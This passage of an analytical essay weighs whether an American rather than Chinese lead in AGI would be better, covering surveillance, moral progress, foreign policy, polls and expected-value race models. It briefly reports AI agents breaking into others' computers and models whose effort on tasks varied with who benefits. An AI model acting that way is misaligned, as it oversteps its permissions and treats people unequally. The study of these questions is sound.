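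American companies to a large degree designed and built China's surveillance state over 25 years, according to an Associated Press investigation published by Fortune (2025). They sold billions of dollars' worth of technology to Chinese police, government bodies and surveillance companies, and introduced predictive policing to China, despite repeated warnings from Congress. The technology's American origin did not make it liberal, which counts against premise 2 as a claim about where people build AI but supports the version about who controls it.

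The party uses AI in the rest of China too. *The party's AI* (Ryan, Allen et al., 2025) describes its use in censorship, policing and the courts. The report is from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a think tank that gets much of its money from the Australian government. According to CNN, the findings include systems that predict public demonstrations and monitor prisoners' moods. ASPI also tested Chinese models on 200 politically sensitive images and found censorship at several layers, so removing one filter may not end it.

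A project in Wuhan gives some idea of what Chinese officials might want from more capable AI. *Wuhan's AI Development* (Hannas, Chang and Chou, 2025) describes a "social simulator" that an institute led by Peking University is developing there. It models a virtual society of millions of people so that officials can see the likely long-term effects of a decision before they make it. It also combines data on individuals, groups and public services to give early warning of problems. The developers build values into the AI, partly to protect the CCP's priorities. The simulator's backers see Wuhan as a step towards using it throughout China.

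Some of this would be useful anywhere. A mayor could test a flood plan on a simulated city and make fewer mistakes. But officials might also use the simulator to work out which arrests would stop a protest from spreading, and researchers on a related project at Tsinghua University already study the spread of "inflammatory messages". Most of what Hannas and colleagues know about the simulator comes from its developers, who have good reason to exaggerate how well it works.

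China also sells such tools abroad. *Chinese Surveillance and AI* (Schneier, 2025) quotes a summary of the ASPI report that calls China the world's largest exporter of AI-powered surveillance technology.

*China won't win the AI race but would it be much worse* argues that these facts can't settle the comparison, because America misuses AI as well. The post accuses the White House of using AI to assist in illegal wars and to hack foreign governments and companies. These charges are serious, but they mostly concern what America does to foreigners, so they do little to show that Americans would be as badly off under their own government's AI as Uyghurs are under the CCP's.

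### Comfortable lives and little moral progress

The most developed long-run assessment is *How good would a CCP-dominated AI future be?*, which Oscar Delaney posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in October 2025. Delaney works on international AI governance but claims no particular expertise on China. He takes a fairly utilitarian view, caring mainly about how well lives go, and considers trillions of future people, some of them perhaps digital.

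Delaney first argues that some of the usual reasons to dislike the CCP would matter less in the long run. The first is its treatment of minorities. He expects nearly everyone in a CCP-led future to be culturally Han Chinese, because the party might forcibly assimilate minorities or exclude them from space settlement. The suffering of today's Uyghurs and Tibetans, which he calls deeply tragic, would then be a tiny part of the total.

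The arithmetic is right, but it makes the success of the persecution a point in the party's favour. It also depends on the party not finding new people to persecute. A government that treats religious Uyghurs as a threat today might one day treat followers of a new religion or disobedient digital minds the same way.

Delaney's second argument is that repression might ease. Rulers censor and arrest people because they fear losing power. If a superintelligence made rebellion hopeless, and everyone knew it, the party could let people complain without risking its power. Tiny drones could stop anyone who turned violent, so the police would have less reason to monitor what people thought.

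Ordinary Chinese people have much more freedom in their private lives than they had under Mao, although the party's surveillance is far better now. Perhaps better surveillance is one reason the party can safely interfere less.

Delaney himself raises the main objection, that authoritarian governments have rarely relaxed control even when secure. Xi Jinping faced no serious rival when the mass detentions in Xinjiang began, and censorship has become stricter under him.

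Governments also control people for reasons other than fear of rebellion. For 35 years, the one-child policy stopped most urban couples from having a second child. The party thought fewer births would be good for the country, and it was willing to use forced abortions and sterilisations to enforce the policy. A party with no fear of rebellion could still hold strong views about how people should live, and AGI would give it better tools for enforcing them.

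Fear sometimes makes rulers kinder, too. In late November 2022, people in several Chinese cities protested against the strict COVID lockdowns, and within weeks the government dropped most of the rules. It had other reasons to change course, including the cost, but the protests probably helped. A government with nothing to fear from protesters could have ignored them.

Delaney tentatively concludes that people might have somewhat more personal freedom than they do in China today. He adds that freedom of speech may not be worth much if speech can't change anything. He thinks a superintelligence could run a planned economy well enough to avoid disasters like the Great Leap Forward. So he expects average welfare to be fairly high, perhaps higher than many pessimists assume.

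Delaney still prefers an American lead, because he thinks a CCP-led future would miss most of the value a future could have. In recent centuries, people have come to care more about the interests of peasants, women, ethnic minorities and animals. His impression is that most of these changes began in the West. He expects the best possible future to look strange to us, and thinks a plural society is more likely to find it than one where a few party leaders hold nearly all the power.

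This is close to MacAskill's argument for pluralism, but Delaney uses it to compare two actual countries, so it depends on facts about them. When a reader asked for evidence that moral philosophy is stronger in the West, Delaney admitted that his claim was based more on impressions than on data, and that he finds Western philosophy more useful. People usually think moral progress has happened wherever others have come to agree with them, so a Confucian might see it in very different places.

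Animals are a good test because Delaney thinks their treatment could matter enormously in the far future. Western countries have stronger animal-welfare movements, and China has no general law against cruelty to animals. But another reader suggested that China's leaders might switch to meat substitutes sooner, simply because they were more efficient. In 2022, China's agriculture ministry included meat grown from cells in its five-year plan. Two years later, Florida and Alabama banned its sale. If cheap substitutes end factory farming, whether a country allows their sale may matter more than how good its moral philosophers are.

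Taiwan's recent history supports Delaney's point that the problem is the CCP's system rather than Chinese culture. Taiwan was still under martial law in 1986. Ten years later its people directly elected their president, and in 2019 it became the first place in Asia to legalise same-sex marriage. Moral views there evidently changed quickly once people were free to argue about them. But Taiwan has a small population and depended heavily on American protection, so it doesn't show that the mainland would have taken the same path.

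### Would the party stay the same?

One reader thought Delaney's picture was too static, because China's leaders have changed their outlook several times within a century. The party took landlords' property in the early 1950s, but 50 years later it was admitting private entrepreneurs as members. Anyone who predicted its future from its conduct in 1968 would have been badly wrong about 1998.

Delaney replied that a superintelligence could also help leaders fix their values in place, unless they deliberately chose to stay open to change. History supports him more than it first seems to, because China's biggest change of direction came after Mao died in 1976. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, an essay on LessWrong, points out that Stalin and Mao both stayed in power until they died, and that advanced AI might extend a ruler's life indefinitely. If Mao had lived another hundred years,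 Deng Xiaoping might never have been able to begin his reforms.

The essay describes today's CCP as authoritarian but pragmatic, and far less fanatical than it was under Mao. According to the essay, though, an authoritarian state can become totalitarian fairly easily, because the ruler already has most of the means of control and only needs to strengthen them. A ruler who tried this in a democracy would first have to dismantle courts, elections and a free press. So even if Xi or his successor ruled tolerably, people would have little protection against the next ruler.

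Delaney's critics can reply that America might lose its protections too, and with them the advantage he sees in pluralism. He acknowledges the risk, but still thinks a country that might lose its democracy is a better choice than one that has none.

### Would the party share the wealth more evenly?

Some people think the CCP would be better at sharing the wealth from AGI. It is at least nominally a communist party, and it has shown that it can control billionaires. In America, the owners of AI companies might end up with nearly everything, and everyone else would live on whatever the owners agreed to give them. One commenter on *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?* considers a fair distribution of resources at least 100 times as important as American free speech.

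*China won't win the AI race but would it be much worse* suggests judging how a country would share future abundance by how it shares its wealth now. It applies this test to America, which still has a lot of poverty after decades as the world's largest economy, and predicts that AI will entrench an oligarchy there.

China doesn't do well on the same test. Its poorest people are far better off than they were, but its income inequality is similar to America's. The basic rural pension averages a little over 200 yuan (about $30) a month, while retired civil servants get many times as much. Xi has campaigned for "common prosperity" since 2021, but he has also warned against "welfarism", which he thinks makes people lazy. The party might share the proceeds of AGI generously once nobody needed to work, because laziness would no longer be a problem, but its record so far gives little reason to count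 on that.

Delaney worries that a state will stop looking after people who are no longer useful unless they keep some political power. He thinks the CCP would probably still provide for its citizens, but he would be more surprised if America let its people fall into serious deprivation than if China did. This depends on Americans keeping their votes. If they lost them, a party with an egalitarian ideology could well be more generous than a few company owners with no ideology.

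### A survey about hell

Another reply to Delaney is that many people in the West also hold dangerous moral beliefs. If moral ideas matter so much for the far future, we should count the bad ones too. One reader cited the belief that some people deserve eternal punishment, which is far more common in the West than the utilitarian ideas Delaney likes. In a 2021 Pew survey, 62% of American adults said they believed in hell (Christianity Today, 2021).

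People can believe in hell without wanting to create one, however. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* surveyed 3,082 adults in six countries and asked whether humanity ought to build a hell, supposing there isn't one already, where evildoers would suffer terribly and without end. The survey included this question because a superintelligence might be able to keep minds in pain for as long as its owner liked.

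To exclude careless answers, they counted only people who agreed with such a statement, separately chose "forever" as the length of the punishment, and said that at least 1% of humanity deserved it. About 16–19% of Chinese respondents and 10–14% of American ones met all three conditions, depending on the wording. This is the opposite of what Delaney's reader expected, since most of the Chinese respondents were atheists or agnostics.

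The data are too poor to show that Chinese people are more vengeful. Only 1,084 of the 3,082 respondents passed the checks for attention and consistency. Before those checks, a quarter of the Chinese respondents apparently said that at least 58% of humanity deserved unbearable pain forever. After the checks, that 58% fell to 10%. Many of the excluded people probably clicked at random to get paid, and some who did much the same may have passed.

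The researchers also recruited their Chinese and American respondents through different services. Of the Americans, 39% were atheists or agnostics, compared with about 14% in another, more representative American sample. If religious people are more supportive of eternal punishment, the survey may have underestimated American support for it.

We would learn fairly little about the two futures even from perfect survey data, because the respondents wouldn't control the AI. China's leaders are officially atheists, which counts slightly in the CCP's favour because, according to the essay, religious fanaticism poses some of the worst risks. A democracy, by contrast, gives more influence to ordinary people, including the one in ten who might want to build a hell. Limits on what a majority may do to others matter as much here as elections do.

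### Would China impose its system on other countries?

Much of the fear of a Chinese lead is about conquest, and some people think the West greatly exaggerates this danger. China has one acknowledged overseas military base, in Djibouti, while America has more than 700 by some counts. China officially spends about 1.7% of its national income on its armed forces, half the American share. Since 1964 it has promised never to use nuclear weapons first. It has also settled most of its land borders by negotiation, often accepting less than half of the disputed territory.

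Henry Kissinger, the former American secretary of state, drew a similar contrast in *On China*. He thought Americans feel obliged to spread their values everywhere, whereas China does not claim that its institutions suit other countries. A commenter on *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?* applies this to AI, suggesting that an AI with Chinese values might let foreigners keep customs it considered inferior as long as they did China no harm. An AI with American values might feel obliged to act against the Taliban even if they never troubled America again. The commenter prefers American values, but thinks they make it more likely that one power will dominate the world.

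The American record gives this some support. The CIA helped overthrow elected governments in Iran in 1953 and Guatemala in 1954, and American wars in Vietnam and Iraq killed a great many people.

But the CCP's record is less peaceful than its defenders suggest. Its forces took control of Tibet in 1950–51 and fought an American-led coalition in Korea from 1950 to 1953, India in 1962, the Soviet Union in 1969 and Vietnam in 1979. Under Mao, it also tried to spread its system abroad by arming communist rebels in Burma and supporting the Khmer Rouge in Cambodia. Defenders can answer that the last of these wars ended more than 45 years ago, and that China has mostly fought its neighbours. The second point offers little reassurance, because a country could conquer most of Asia by attacking one neighbour at a time.

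China claims most of the South China Sea, has built military bases on artificial islands there, and rejected a 2016 ruling by an international tribunal that its broadest claims had no legal basis. These disputes suggest that it will use pressure to get territory it considers its own, but they are weaker evidence about whether it wants to govern countries it doesn't claim, such as Brazil.

Taiwan is the hardest case to classify. Beijing regards it as part of China, separated by a civil war that never formally ended, so an invasion wouldn't show that the party wanted to rule countries it considers foreign. But whether the CCP called it expansion or reunification, the 23 million people there would lose the right to elect their own government. Taiwan also makes most of the world's advanced chips, so taking it could give China a lead in AI.

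China's restraint may reflect its weakness. In 1895, the United States had a small army and few possessions overseas, although its economy was already the world's largest. Within four years, it had taken Puerto Rico, Guam and the Philippines from Spain and was fighting Filipinos who wanted independence. China has also grown rich through trade, which aggression would have put at risk. A superintelligence could end both China's weakness and its need for trade.

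America has been through something like this test. During its four-year monopoly on atomic bombs, it did not use them to conquer the Soviet Union. This is weak evidence of good intentions, because America had few bombs at first and the Soviet army was very strong. China has not been tested in this way, because it has never had a comparable advantage over everyone else.

A peaceful China could still do a lot of harm. It might sell friendly dictators the means to stay in power forever, or the Communist Party might use AI to make its own rule permanent. Chinese restraint abroad would do least to prevent the second outcome, which would affect everyone in China and require no invasion.

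### Three choices that decide the verdict

People who agree on these facts can still disagree about how bad a CCP-led future would be, partly because some care most about people alive now and others about everyone who might ever live. For a Uyghur woman whose brother is in prison, it is no consolation that persecution will be a small part of the future's total suffering. A focus on the present also gives the party more credit for reducing poverty. On Delaney's view, persecution and poverty reduction both matter much less than whether moral progress continues for the next million years.

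A second choice is whether to focus on average welfare or on the best future we could achieve. Suppose a comfortable life for everyone is worth 1 point and the best possible future is worth 100. Suppose a CCP-led future would certainly be worth 1, while an American-led one has a 90% chance of being worth 1 and a 10% chance of being worth 100. If you only want people to live comfortably, the two are equally good. If you want the best achievable future, the American-led one has an expected value of 10.9 points, nearly 11 times that of the CCP-led one.

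This result depends on nothing going terribly wrong. Some people expect an American-led future to vary more in both directions, because more people would be free to do what they liked with powerful AI, including torturing digital minds. If we move 10 percentage points of probability from the comfortable outcome to one worth −100, the expected value of the American future falls to 0.8, slightly below the Chinese one. The openness that makes moral progress possible might therefore make the American future worse on average. A CCP-led future could also go terribly wrong, and a ruler like Mao would be enough to reverse the result again.

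The third choice is how much weight to give freedom apart from its effects. Delaney says his utilitarian approach makes the CCP look better than it would to someone who valued democracy or human rights for their own sake. A woman in Chengdu in 2100 might have a pleasant flat, excellent medical care and an AI tailored to her tastes. She could complain about the government, but neither she nor her grandchildren could ever replace it. A utilitarian might ask only whether she is happy. Mill would think she had lost something important even if she never missed it, and he would say the same about a woman in Chicago whose president could never be removed.

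## Whether people outside the West would benefit

A woman in Lagos can't vote out the American president or the leaders of the CCP. According to premise 4, she would still be better off if America led in AGI. Premise 3 doesn't establish this, because an elected government may neglect people who can't vote for it, as the famines in British-ruled India showed.

### Rights at home and concern for foreigners

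Liberal values are much more about how a government should treat the people it rules than about what it owes everyone else. Someone can believe in free speech and fair trials and still want the government to spend all its tax revenue at home. Equal concern for all people is a separate moral view that many liberals reject.

Foreigners have one advantage in dealing with a liberal society, because its citizens are free to campaign for them. In the early 2000s, AIDS activists and evangelical Christians pressed Washington to pay for HIV treatment in poor countries. These campaigners could vote in American elections, unlike the patients they wanted to help. President George W. Bush started the PEPFAR programme in 2003, and the American government credits it with saving about 25 million lives. A similar campaign would struggle to get started in China, because the CCP tightly controls independent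 organisations.

The next government can undo what such a campaign achieves. In 2025, the Trump administration closed USAID, the main American aid agency, and cancelled most of its programmes. Cavalcanti and colleagues projected in *The Lancet* that year that the cuts could cause 14 million extra deaths by 2030. Other donors might fill some of the gap, so the real number could be much lower.

Dictatorships have sometimes done a great deal for foreigners too. In 1958, the Soviet Union proposed eradicating smallpox worldwide, and it later donated more than a billion doses of vaccine.

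AGI might make Western countries so rich that they could do a lot for people elsewhere even if they cared only a little about them. The United States spent about $70 billion a year on foreign aid before the 2025 cuts. If AGI made its economy ten times as large and the share going to aid stayed the same, aid would rise to $700 billion a year, or almost $900 for each of the roughly 800 million people in extreme poverty. But that share fell from about half of 1% of national income in 1960 to about a quarter of 1% in 2023, even though Americans became more than three times as rich.

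### War, coups and sanctions

Immanuel Kant argued in 1795 that citizens who have to fight and pay for a war will be slow to agree to one. Political scientists have since found that established democracies almost never go to war with each other. Some doubt that democracy is the reason, since there were few democracies before 1945 and most of the later ones were allies against the Soviet Union.

Even if democracy is the reason, the finding applies only to pairs of democracies. Democracies have fought many wars against autocracies, and by V-Dem's count more than two-thirds of humanity lives in autocracies. Having an elected government hasn't always protected countries from covert action either. Besides the coups in Iran and Guatemala, the CIA spent years undermining Chile's elected president, Salvador Allende, before the army overthrew him in 1973. The political scientist Lindsey O'Rourke counts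 64 covert American attempts to change foreign governments between 1947 and 1989.

AI would also weaken Kant's reason for expecting peace, which was that citizens would hesitate to start a war they had to fight and pay for. If robots did the fighting and AGI generated the money for them, voters would have much less to lose from a war, and only people on the other side would die.

Sanctions already work a little like this, because they do little harm to the country that imposes them. In *The Lancet Global Health* (2025), Rodríguez, Rendón and Weisbrot estimated that sanctions imposed without United Nations backing, mostly by America and Europe, were associated with about 560,000 deaths a year. This estimate is very uncertain, because it is hard to separate the effect of sanctions from that of the crises and bad governments that prompted them. But sanctions that cut off a country's trade can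 clearly hurt people who had no part in its government's decisions.

### China's loans and boycotts

China has committed more than a trillion dollars to developing countries since 2000, mostly as loans. It rarely asks borrowers to hold elections or reform their courts, and it has financed many projects that Western lenders wouldn't. Zambia got roads, an airport terminal and a hydroelectric dam, but it defaulted on its foreign debt in 2020 and waited more than two years for a deal with China and its other official creditors. Gelpern and colleagues read 100 Chinese loan contracts for *How China Lends* (2021) and found many secrecy clauses, as well as terms that could let the lender influence the borrower's policies.

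China also uses trade to punish criticism. After the Nobel committee in Oslo gave Liu Xiaobo the Peace Prize in 2010, China restricted imports of Norwegian salmon. After Australia called for an inquiry into the origins of COVID-19 in 2020, China put heavy tariffs on Australian barley and wine. If other countries came to depend on Chinese AGI for medicine and government, the CCP could threaten to cut them off for much smaller offences, and people far from China might stop criticising it.

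America could make the same kind of threat. In 2025, Trump put a 50% tariff on many Brazilian goods, partly because Brazil was prosecuting its former president, Jair Bolsonaro, a Trump ally.

America has done more to both help and harm people abroad than China has, largely because it has had more power there. In America's favour, its citizens can publicly oppose what their government does abroad. Protests against the Vietnam War helped end American involvement, but only after very many Vietnamese people had died.

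### What people in other countries think

Gallup's World Poll asks people whether they approve or disapprove of how other countries' leaders are doing their jobs. *China Edges Past U.S. in Global Approval Ratings* (Ray, Vigers and Ritter) reports that in 2025, across more than 130 countries, median approval was 36% for China and 31% for the United States. This was China's widest lead in nearly 20 years, and it came more from a fall in the US rating than from a rise in China's. The year before, the United States had led by 39% to 32%. In 45% of the countries, more people disapproved than approved of each power.

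People's views differ when the question is about AI. In Pew Research Center's *Trust in the EU, U.S. and China to regulate use of AI* (2025), a median of 53% of people across 25 countries had at least some trust in the European Union "to regulate the use of artificial intelligence effectively", compared with 37% for the United States and 27% for China. Pew interviewed 28,333 people outside America between 8 January and 26 April 2025, according to Axios' *Americans lead the world in AI anxiety* (2025), and surveyed 3,605 Americans separately. The table gives the results for some countries outside the West.

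| Country | Trust the United States | Trust China |
|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | 79% | 79% |
| India | 64% | 27% |
| Kenya | 62% | 61% |
| Indonesia | 54% | 64% |
| South Africa | 50% | 57% |
| Japan | 41% | 7% |
| Brazil | 35% | 32% |
| Mexico | 24% | 38% |
| Turkey | 23% | 32% |

China was ahead in only six of the 25 countries. Five were middle-income countries, and the sixth was Italy, where China led by one point. The survey didn't include people in China, whom the choice would affect most.

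Opinion may have changed since. Pew Research Center's *People in Many Countries Now View China More Positively Than the U.S* (2026) reports a survey of 42,151 adults in 36 countries, conducted between 8 February and 13 May 2026. The United States was more popular than China in only six of them. In the 17 middle-income countries where Pew asked about foreign policy, a median of 75% said the United States interferes in other countries' affairs a great deal or a fair amount, compared with 45% for China. In South Africa, 64% thought China takes the interests of countries like theirs into account, and 42% thought the United States does. Pew didn't repeat the question about regulating AI.

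These surveys are evidence of a country's legitimacy, meaning whether people accept its right to lead. Legitimacy matters here because whoever controls AGI may make decisions for billions of people who have no vote. If most of them would rather be led by somebody else, anyone claiming to build AGI for their benefit should at least ask them what they want.

But approval doesn't show who would govern better. In the 2026 survey, 35% of Mexicans said the Chinese government respects its people's personal freedoms, while only 20% said the same of the American government. Yet Freedom House rates America far freer than China. Mexicans may have been thinking about how America treats Mexicans, or may know little about life in China. Ratings of America also depend heavily on who is president. Gallup recorded 49% approval in 2009, under Barack Obama, and 30% in Trump's first year.

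Some of China's neighbours are much less keen on it. India, Japan, the Philippines and South Korea prefer America, while Canada and Mexico, America's neighbours, now prefer China. People may think better of a great power when it is too far away to put much pressure on them, though Pakistan borders China and is very friendly to it. A country that led in AGI could put pressure on everyone, so its popularity in distant countries might not last.

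### Who would get to use the AI

American companies already keep some people from using their models. OpenAI blocked developers in China from its service in July 2024. In September 2025, Anthropic barred companies that are more than half Chinese-owned, wherever they operate, so an engineer at a Chinese-owned firm in Singapore could no longer use Claude at work. Security is one reason for these rules, since Chinese law can require companies to help the country's intelligence services. The CCP also blocks ChatGPT, so most people in China would have had trouble using it anyway.

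Chinese open-weight models are much easier to get. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) reports that they made up 41% of downloads last year on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, more than the American share. It also cites data suggesting that some Chinese models can handle about 75% of the engineering tasks in one company's records at around a fifth of the cost of American ones. A hospital in Nairobi could run such a model on its own computers, and neither the US nor the Chinese government could switch it off.

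The same might not be true of AGI. Chinese companies publish their models partly to win users from American rivals, and a company in the lead might keep its best model to itself. The CCP might also forbid publication if it thought the model could threaten its rule. A hospital given the weights of an AGI would still need enough chips to run it. Kumari reports that America has 74% of the world's computing power.

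The United States and China both say they will share the benefits of AI. In July 2025, Trump ordered officials to promote exports of complete American AI systems, from chips to applications, to allies and partners. The same month, China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a world organisation for cooperation on AI and said China would help developing countries build their own AI abilities. These offers concern today's AI, which both countries want to sell. A country with a superintelligence would need customers much less, so it might not keep the promises it made to win them.

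Amodei's plan would share more, but only with governments that accepted the democracies' terms. Foreigners would have a better guarantee if they held something the leading country couldn't take back, such as a stake in the data centres or a vote on how the system is used. Otherwise their access to AGI could end as suddenly as USAID's programmes did.

### China's case against blocs

In its *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), China's government opposes "drawing ideological lines or forming exclusive groups" to stop other countries from developing AI. It wants all countries to have equal rights to develop and use the technology, whatever their size or social system, and developing countries to have more influence over the rules. It also opposes using technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures to disrupt the supply of AI. Authoritarian governments more generally argue that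 their societies shouldn't have to accept Western values built into AI systems, according to the Lowy Institute's *United States, China or Russia*.

Much of this would appeal to someone in a country that can't get advanced chips. It also suits China, the main target of American chip controls, though China's boycotts of salmon and wine were unilateral coercive measures too. A deeper problem is that the document gives rights to countries, and people's interests often differ from their government's. If a dictator has an equal right to develop AI under his own social system, he has an equal right to use it for censorship. An American AI that refused to help him would be imposing foreign values on his government, but many of his citizens might be grateful.

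Countries that belong to neither side have a complaint against both. *America, China, and the Costs of the Bipolar AI Race* (Vashistha, 2026) argues that the rest of the world has little say in how AI is built, tested and governed. Kumari, writing in an Indian newspaper, worries that access to chips and frontier models will depend on alliances, leaving other countries to live with decisions they did not make. Even if Premise 4 is true, it doesn't answer this complaint. Nigerians might be better off under American than Chinese leadership and still reasonably want a fair procedure that gives them a say.

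### Do American models value everyone equally?

If AGI makes many decisions itself, how it treats foreigners will depend partly on the model. Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, reported that some models seem to value people's lives differently depending on their nationality. They made models choose between pairs of outcomes, such as saving a certain number of people from one country or from another. They then worked out how much utility, or value, the model seemed to give each outcome, and fitted a curve for each country:

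U(N) = a ln(N) + b

Here N is the number of lives, and a and b are constants that the team estimated separately for each country. Suppose a is 1 for both Japan and America, but b is 2.3 higher for Japan. One Japanese life then has the same utility as N American lives when ln(N) = 2.3, which makes N about 10. The team found roughly this exchange rate in OpenAI's GPT-4o, which also ranked Chinese lives above American ones, and Pakistani lives above both.

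This result depends heavily on forcing the model to choose. It would otherwise be alarming, though not because an American model favoured Americans. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) reports that when GPT-4o was given a scale with a neutral option, it chose "No preference" in every comparison between 11 countries. The unequal preferences came back when the scale had no neutral option.

That doesn't rule out bias in the model. People who say they have no preference between two job applicants can still favour one when they have to pick, and an AI allocating scarce medicine would have to pick. Letting models reason first may reduce the bias. *Frontier LLM Race Sex Exchange Rates* quotes Mazeika as saying that this brought the exchange rates much closer to 1, the rate at which lives count equally.

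How a model values outcomes also depends on its task. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) gave five models similar choices, either with no task or while the models were writing a news article, a school essay, a Reddit post or a video script. For a typical pair of outcomes, the exchange rate in one setting was about 2.5 times as high as in another. When asked about matters of taste, such as which country has cooler people, the models leaned towards poorer countries whether they were American (Claude), French (Mistral) or Chinese (Qwen).

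These preferences also do not necessarily affect what a model does. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, told seven models that if their essay or translation won a competition, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome, in some cases saving the lives of people of a certain nationality. If the models' preferences affected their work, they should have written better for outcomes they preferred. Judges who didn't know which outcome was at stake chose the work done for the preferred one 51.2% of the time, about the rate expected by chance. Urging the models to do well raised the figure to 76.8%, so they could have improved their work. However, six of the seven models were Chinese, and *Value Leakage* (2026) found that how long models kept working on a task that earned a donation did depend on who received the donation.

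The best evidence of unequal treatment comes from a more ordinary decision. *Need or Reputation?* (2026) had models choose which of two academics should receive a resource. Several models favoured people from poorer countries, apparently using nationality as a rough sign of need. Two smaller American models did the opposite. Google's Gemma chose the person from the richer region 85% of the time, and Meta's Llama did so 70% of the time. Claude refused to choose in only 3.3% of cases, on the grounds that choosing would be discriminatory.

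A Nigerian scientist's chances could therefore depend on which American model a foundation used. Developers can test for this bias and train it away, which makes it one of the easier problems with premise 4. But even a model that treats everyone equally can distribute only what its owners allow. If Washington reserved medicines developed with AGI for Americans and their allies, the woman in Lagos would not get them.

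## Whether the difference would justify a race

Suppose premises 1 to 4 are true, so that everyone, including the woman in Lagos, would be better off if America led in AGI. That still doesn't mean America should race. Racing makes an American lead more likely, but it may also raise the chance that people lose control of AI altogether.

### Putting numbers on the trade-off

Give a safe future led by the West a score of 1 and a catastrophe such as human extinction a score of 0. A safe future led by China scores v. If d is the probability of catastrophe and w is the probability that the West leads, the expected value is:

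(1 − d)(w + (1 − w)v)

The first bracket is the chance of avoiding catastrophe, and the second is the average value of the future if we do avoid it.

Suppose a Western-led future is worth 1, a Chinese-led future v, and a catastrophe 0. If racing gives the West a 90% chance of leading, with a 30% risk of catastrophe, its expected value is 0.7 × (0.9 + 0.1v), or 0.63 + 0.07v. If pacing cuts the risk to 15% but also cuts the chance of a Western lead to 70%, its expected value is 0.85 × (0.7 + 0.3v), or 0.595 + 0.255v. Racing is then better only if v is below about 0.19. Someone who thought a Chinese-led future would be half as good as a Western-led one should therefore choose pacing, despite strongly preferring a Western lead.

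These numbers are invented, and the answer changes a lot with the risks. The table keeps the chances of a Western lead at 90% and 70%.

| Risk if racing | Risk if pacing | Racing is better if v is below |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1% | 0.95 |
| 20% | 15% | 0.71 |
| 30% | 15% | 0.19 |
| 35% | 15% | −0.05 |

In the last row, racing is the worse choice even if a Chinese-led future would be as bad as extinction. In the first row, racing is better unless the two futures are almost equally good. People also disagree widely about v. It might be near 1 for someone who mainly wants comfortable lives and near 0.1 for someone who cares most about the best achievable future.

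### What the model leaves out

The formula assumes the same risk whoever leads, but Amodei expects Chinese projects to be more dangerous. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) quotes him as saying that they "will run the alignment risks that US companies are carefully preventing". This overstates the care taken by US companies, whose agents had recently broken into other people's computers, but he may be right that Chinese projects would be more dangerous. If a Chinese-led project had a 40% risk of catastrophe whatever America did, and the American risks stayed at 30% and 15%, racing would be better for any v below 0.29 instead of 0.19.

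Some futures could also be worse than extinction, such as one where a dictator uses superintelligence to torture people forever. With v at −1, racing scores 0.56 and pacing 0.34, so someone who expected the CCP to do this should accept a lot of extra risk to prevent it. But an American-led future could go just as badly. Its score of 1 has to be an average over outcomes that include a president who never leaves office, and the worse that average is, the closer a Chinese-led future comes to matching it.

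The most important omission is an agreement between the two countries to slow down. If both did, the West might keep its 90% chance of leading while the risk fell to 15%. The expected value would then be 0.765 + 0.085v, which is higher than that of racing for every v between 0 and 1.

Aschenbrenner thinks such a treaty is fanciful. When America and the Soviet Union cut their nuclear arsenals in the 1980s, each kept thousands of weapons, so neither could gain much by secretly building a few more. But if a few months' lead in AI were decisive, a country could gain dominance by breaking the treaty.

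### A lead as room for caution

Aschenbrenner doesn't expect a treaty, so he relies on a lead for safety. He argues that a country two years ahead could pause for six months while AI is improving itself, or use much of its computing power for alignment research, but that a country two months ahead would be too afraid of its rival to do either. If he is right, a bigger lead reduces the risk of catastrophe, and part of the trade-off in the model doesn't exist.

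Amodei uses the same reasoning to argue for pacing. According to Bauschard, he thinks democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead. He therefore wants that lead to be "as large as possible" (NDTV, *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*).

Amodei believes that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger, but America's lead may be too small to allow that much time. If America is only several months ahead, the minimum Anthropic gave, most of the extra time would have to come from widening the lead or from China slowing down too.

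A lead also helps only if its holder is willing to slow down and give some of it up. Aschenbrenner's plan requires a government to race for years and then hold back just when its AI is improving fastest. An American company might be a year ahead of China but only weeks ahead of another American company. If it stopped for six months, its American competitor would overtake it long before a Chinese company could.

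America could also gain a lead without speeding up. Suppose it paced itself, at a 15% risk, but kept more advanced chips out of China, raising its chance of leading from 70% to 80%. The expected value would be 0.68 + 0.17v, which is better than racing at a 30% risk for any v from 0 to 1. Amodei wants roughly this combination. Trump rejects a slowdown and keeps the controls on the most advanced chips, but NDTV reports that he has been open to selling China Nvidia's H200. Someone whose main aim was to beat China might well prefer Amodei's policy to Trump's.

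### When competitors cut corners

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, used a mathematical model to work out how much more cautious a lead allows a team to be. Each team has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins, so a team can improve its chances by cutting safety. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team scores 1 if it succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival succeeds, where e (enmity) is how much the team would hate to see the rival win. A team's 1 − e is its own version of v.

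Suppose everyone knows that the leader is ahead by Δ in capability. To overtake a leader with safety s, the runner-up has to cut its own safety to just below s − Δ, which gives it an expected score of about s − Δ. If it stays in second place, its expected score is s(1 − e). Overtaking is worthwhile if s − Δ > s(1 − e), or equivalently if s > Δ/e. The leader can therefore keep its safety as high as Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1, without making it worthwhile for the runner-up to overtake.

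With a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 0.6, the leader's safety is 0.5, so there is a 50% chance of disaster. Either doubling the lead or halving the enmity would make the leader completely safe.

This supports Aschenbrenner's claim that a bigger lead allows more caution, but it also gives his critics a good argument. Armstrong and colleagues assume that all teams feel the same enmity, but only the runner-up's enmity affects this calculation. If America is ahead, how careful it can be depends on how much the CCP fears an American victory. Convincing Beijing that such a victory would be tolerable might make everyone safer without reducing America's lead.

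More competitors usually make a disaster more likely. In the model, this is always true when teams know everyone's capability, and when they know nobody's, including their own. The exception is when each team knows only its own capability, because then only weak teams take risks with safety, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others.

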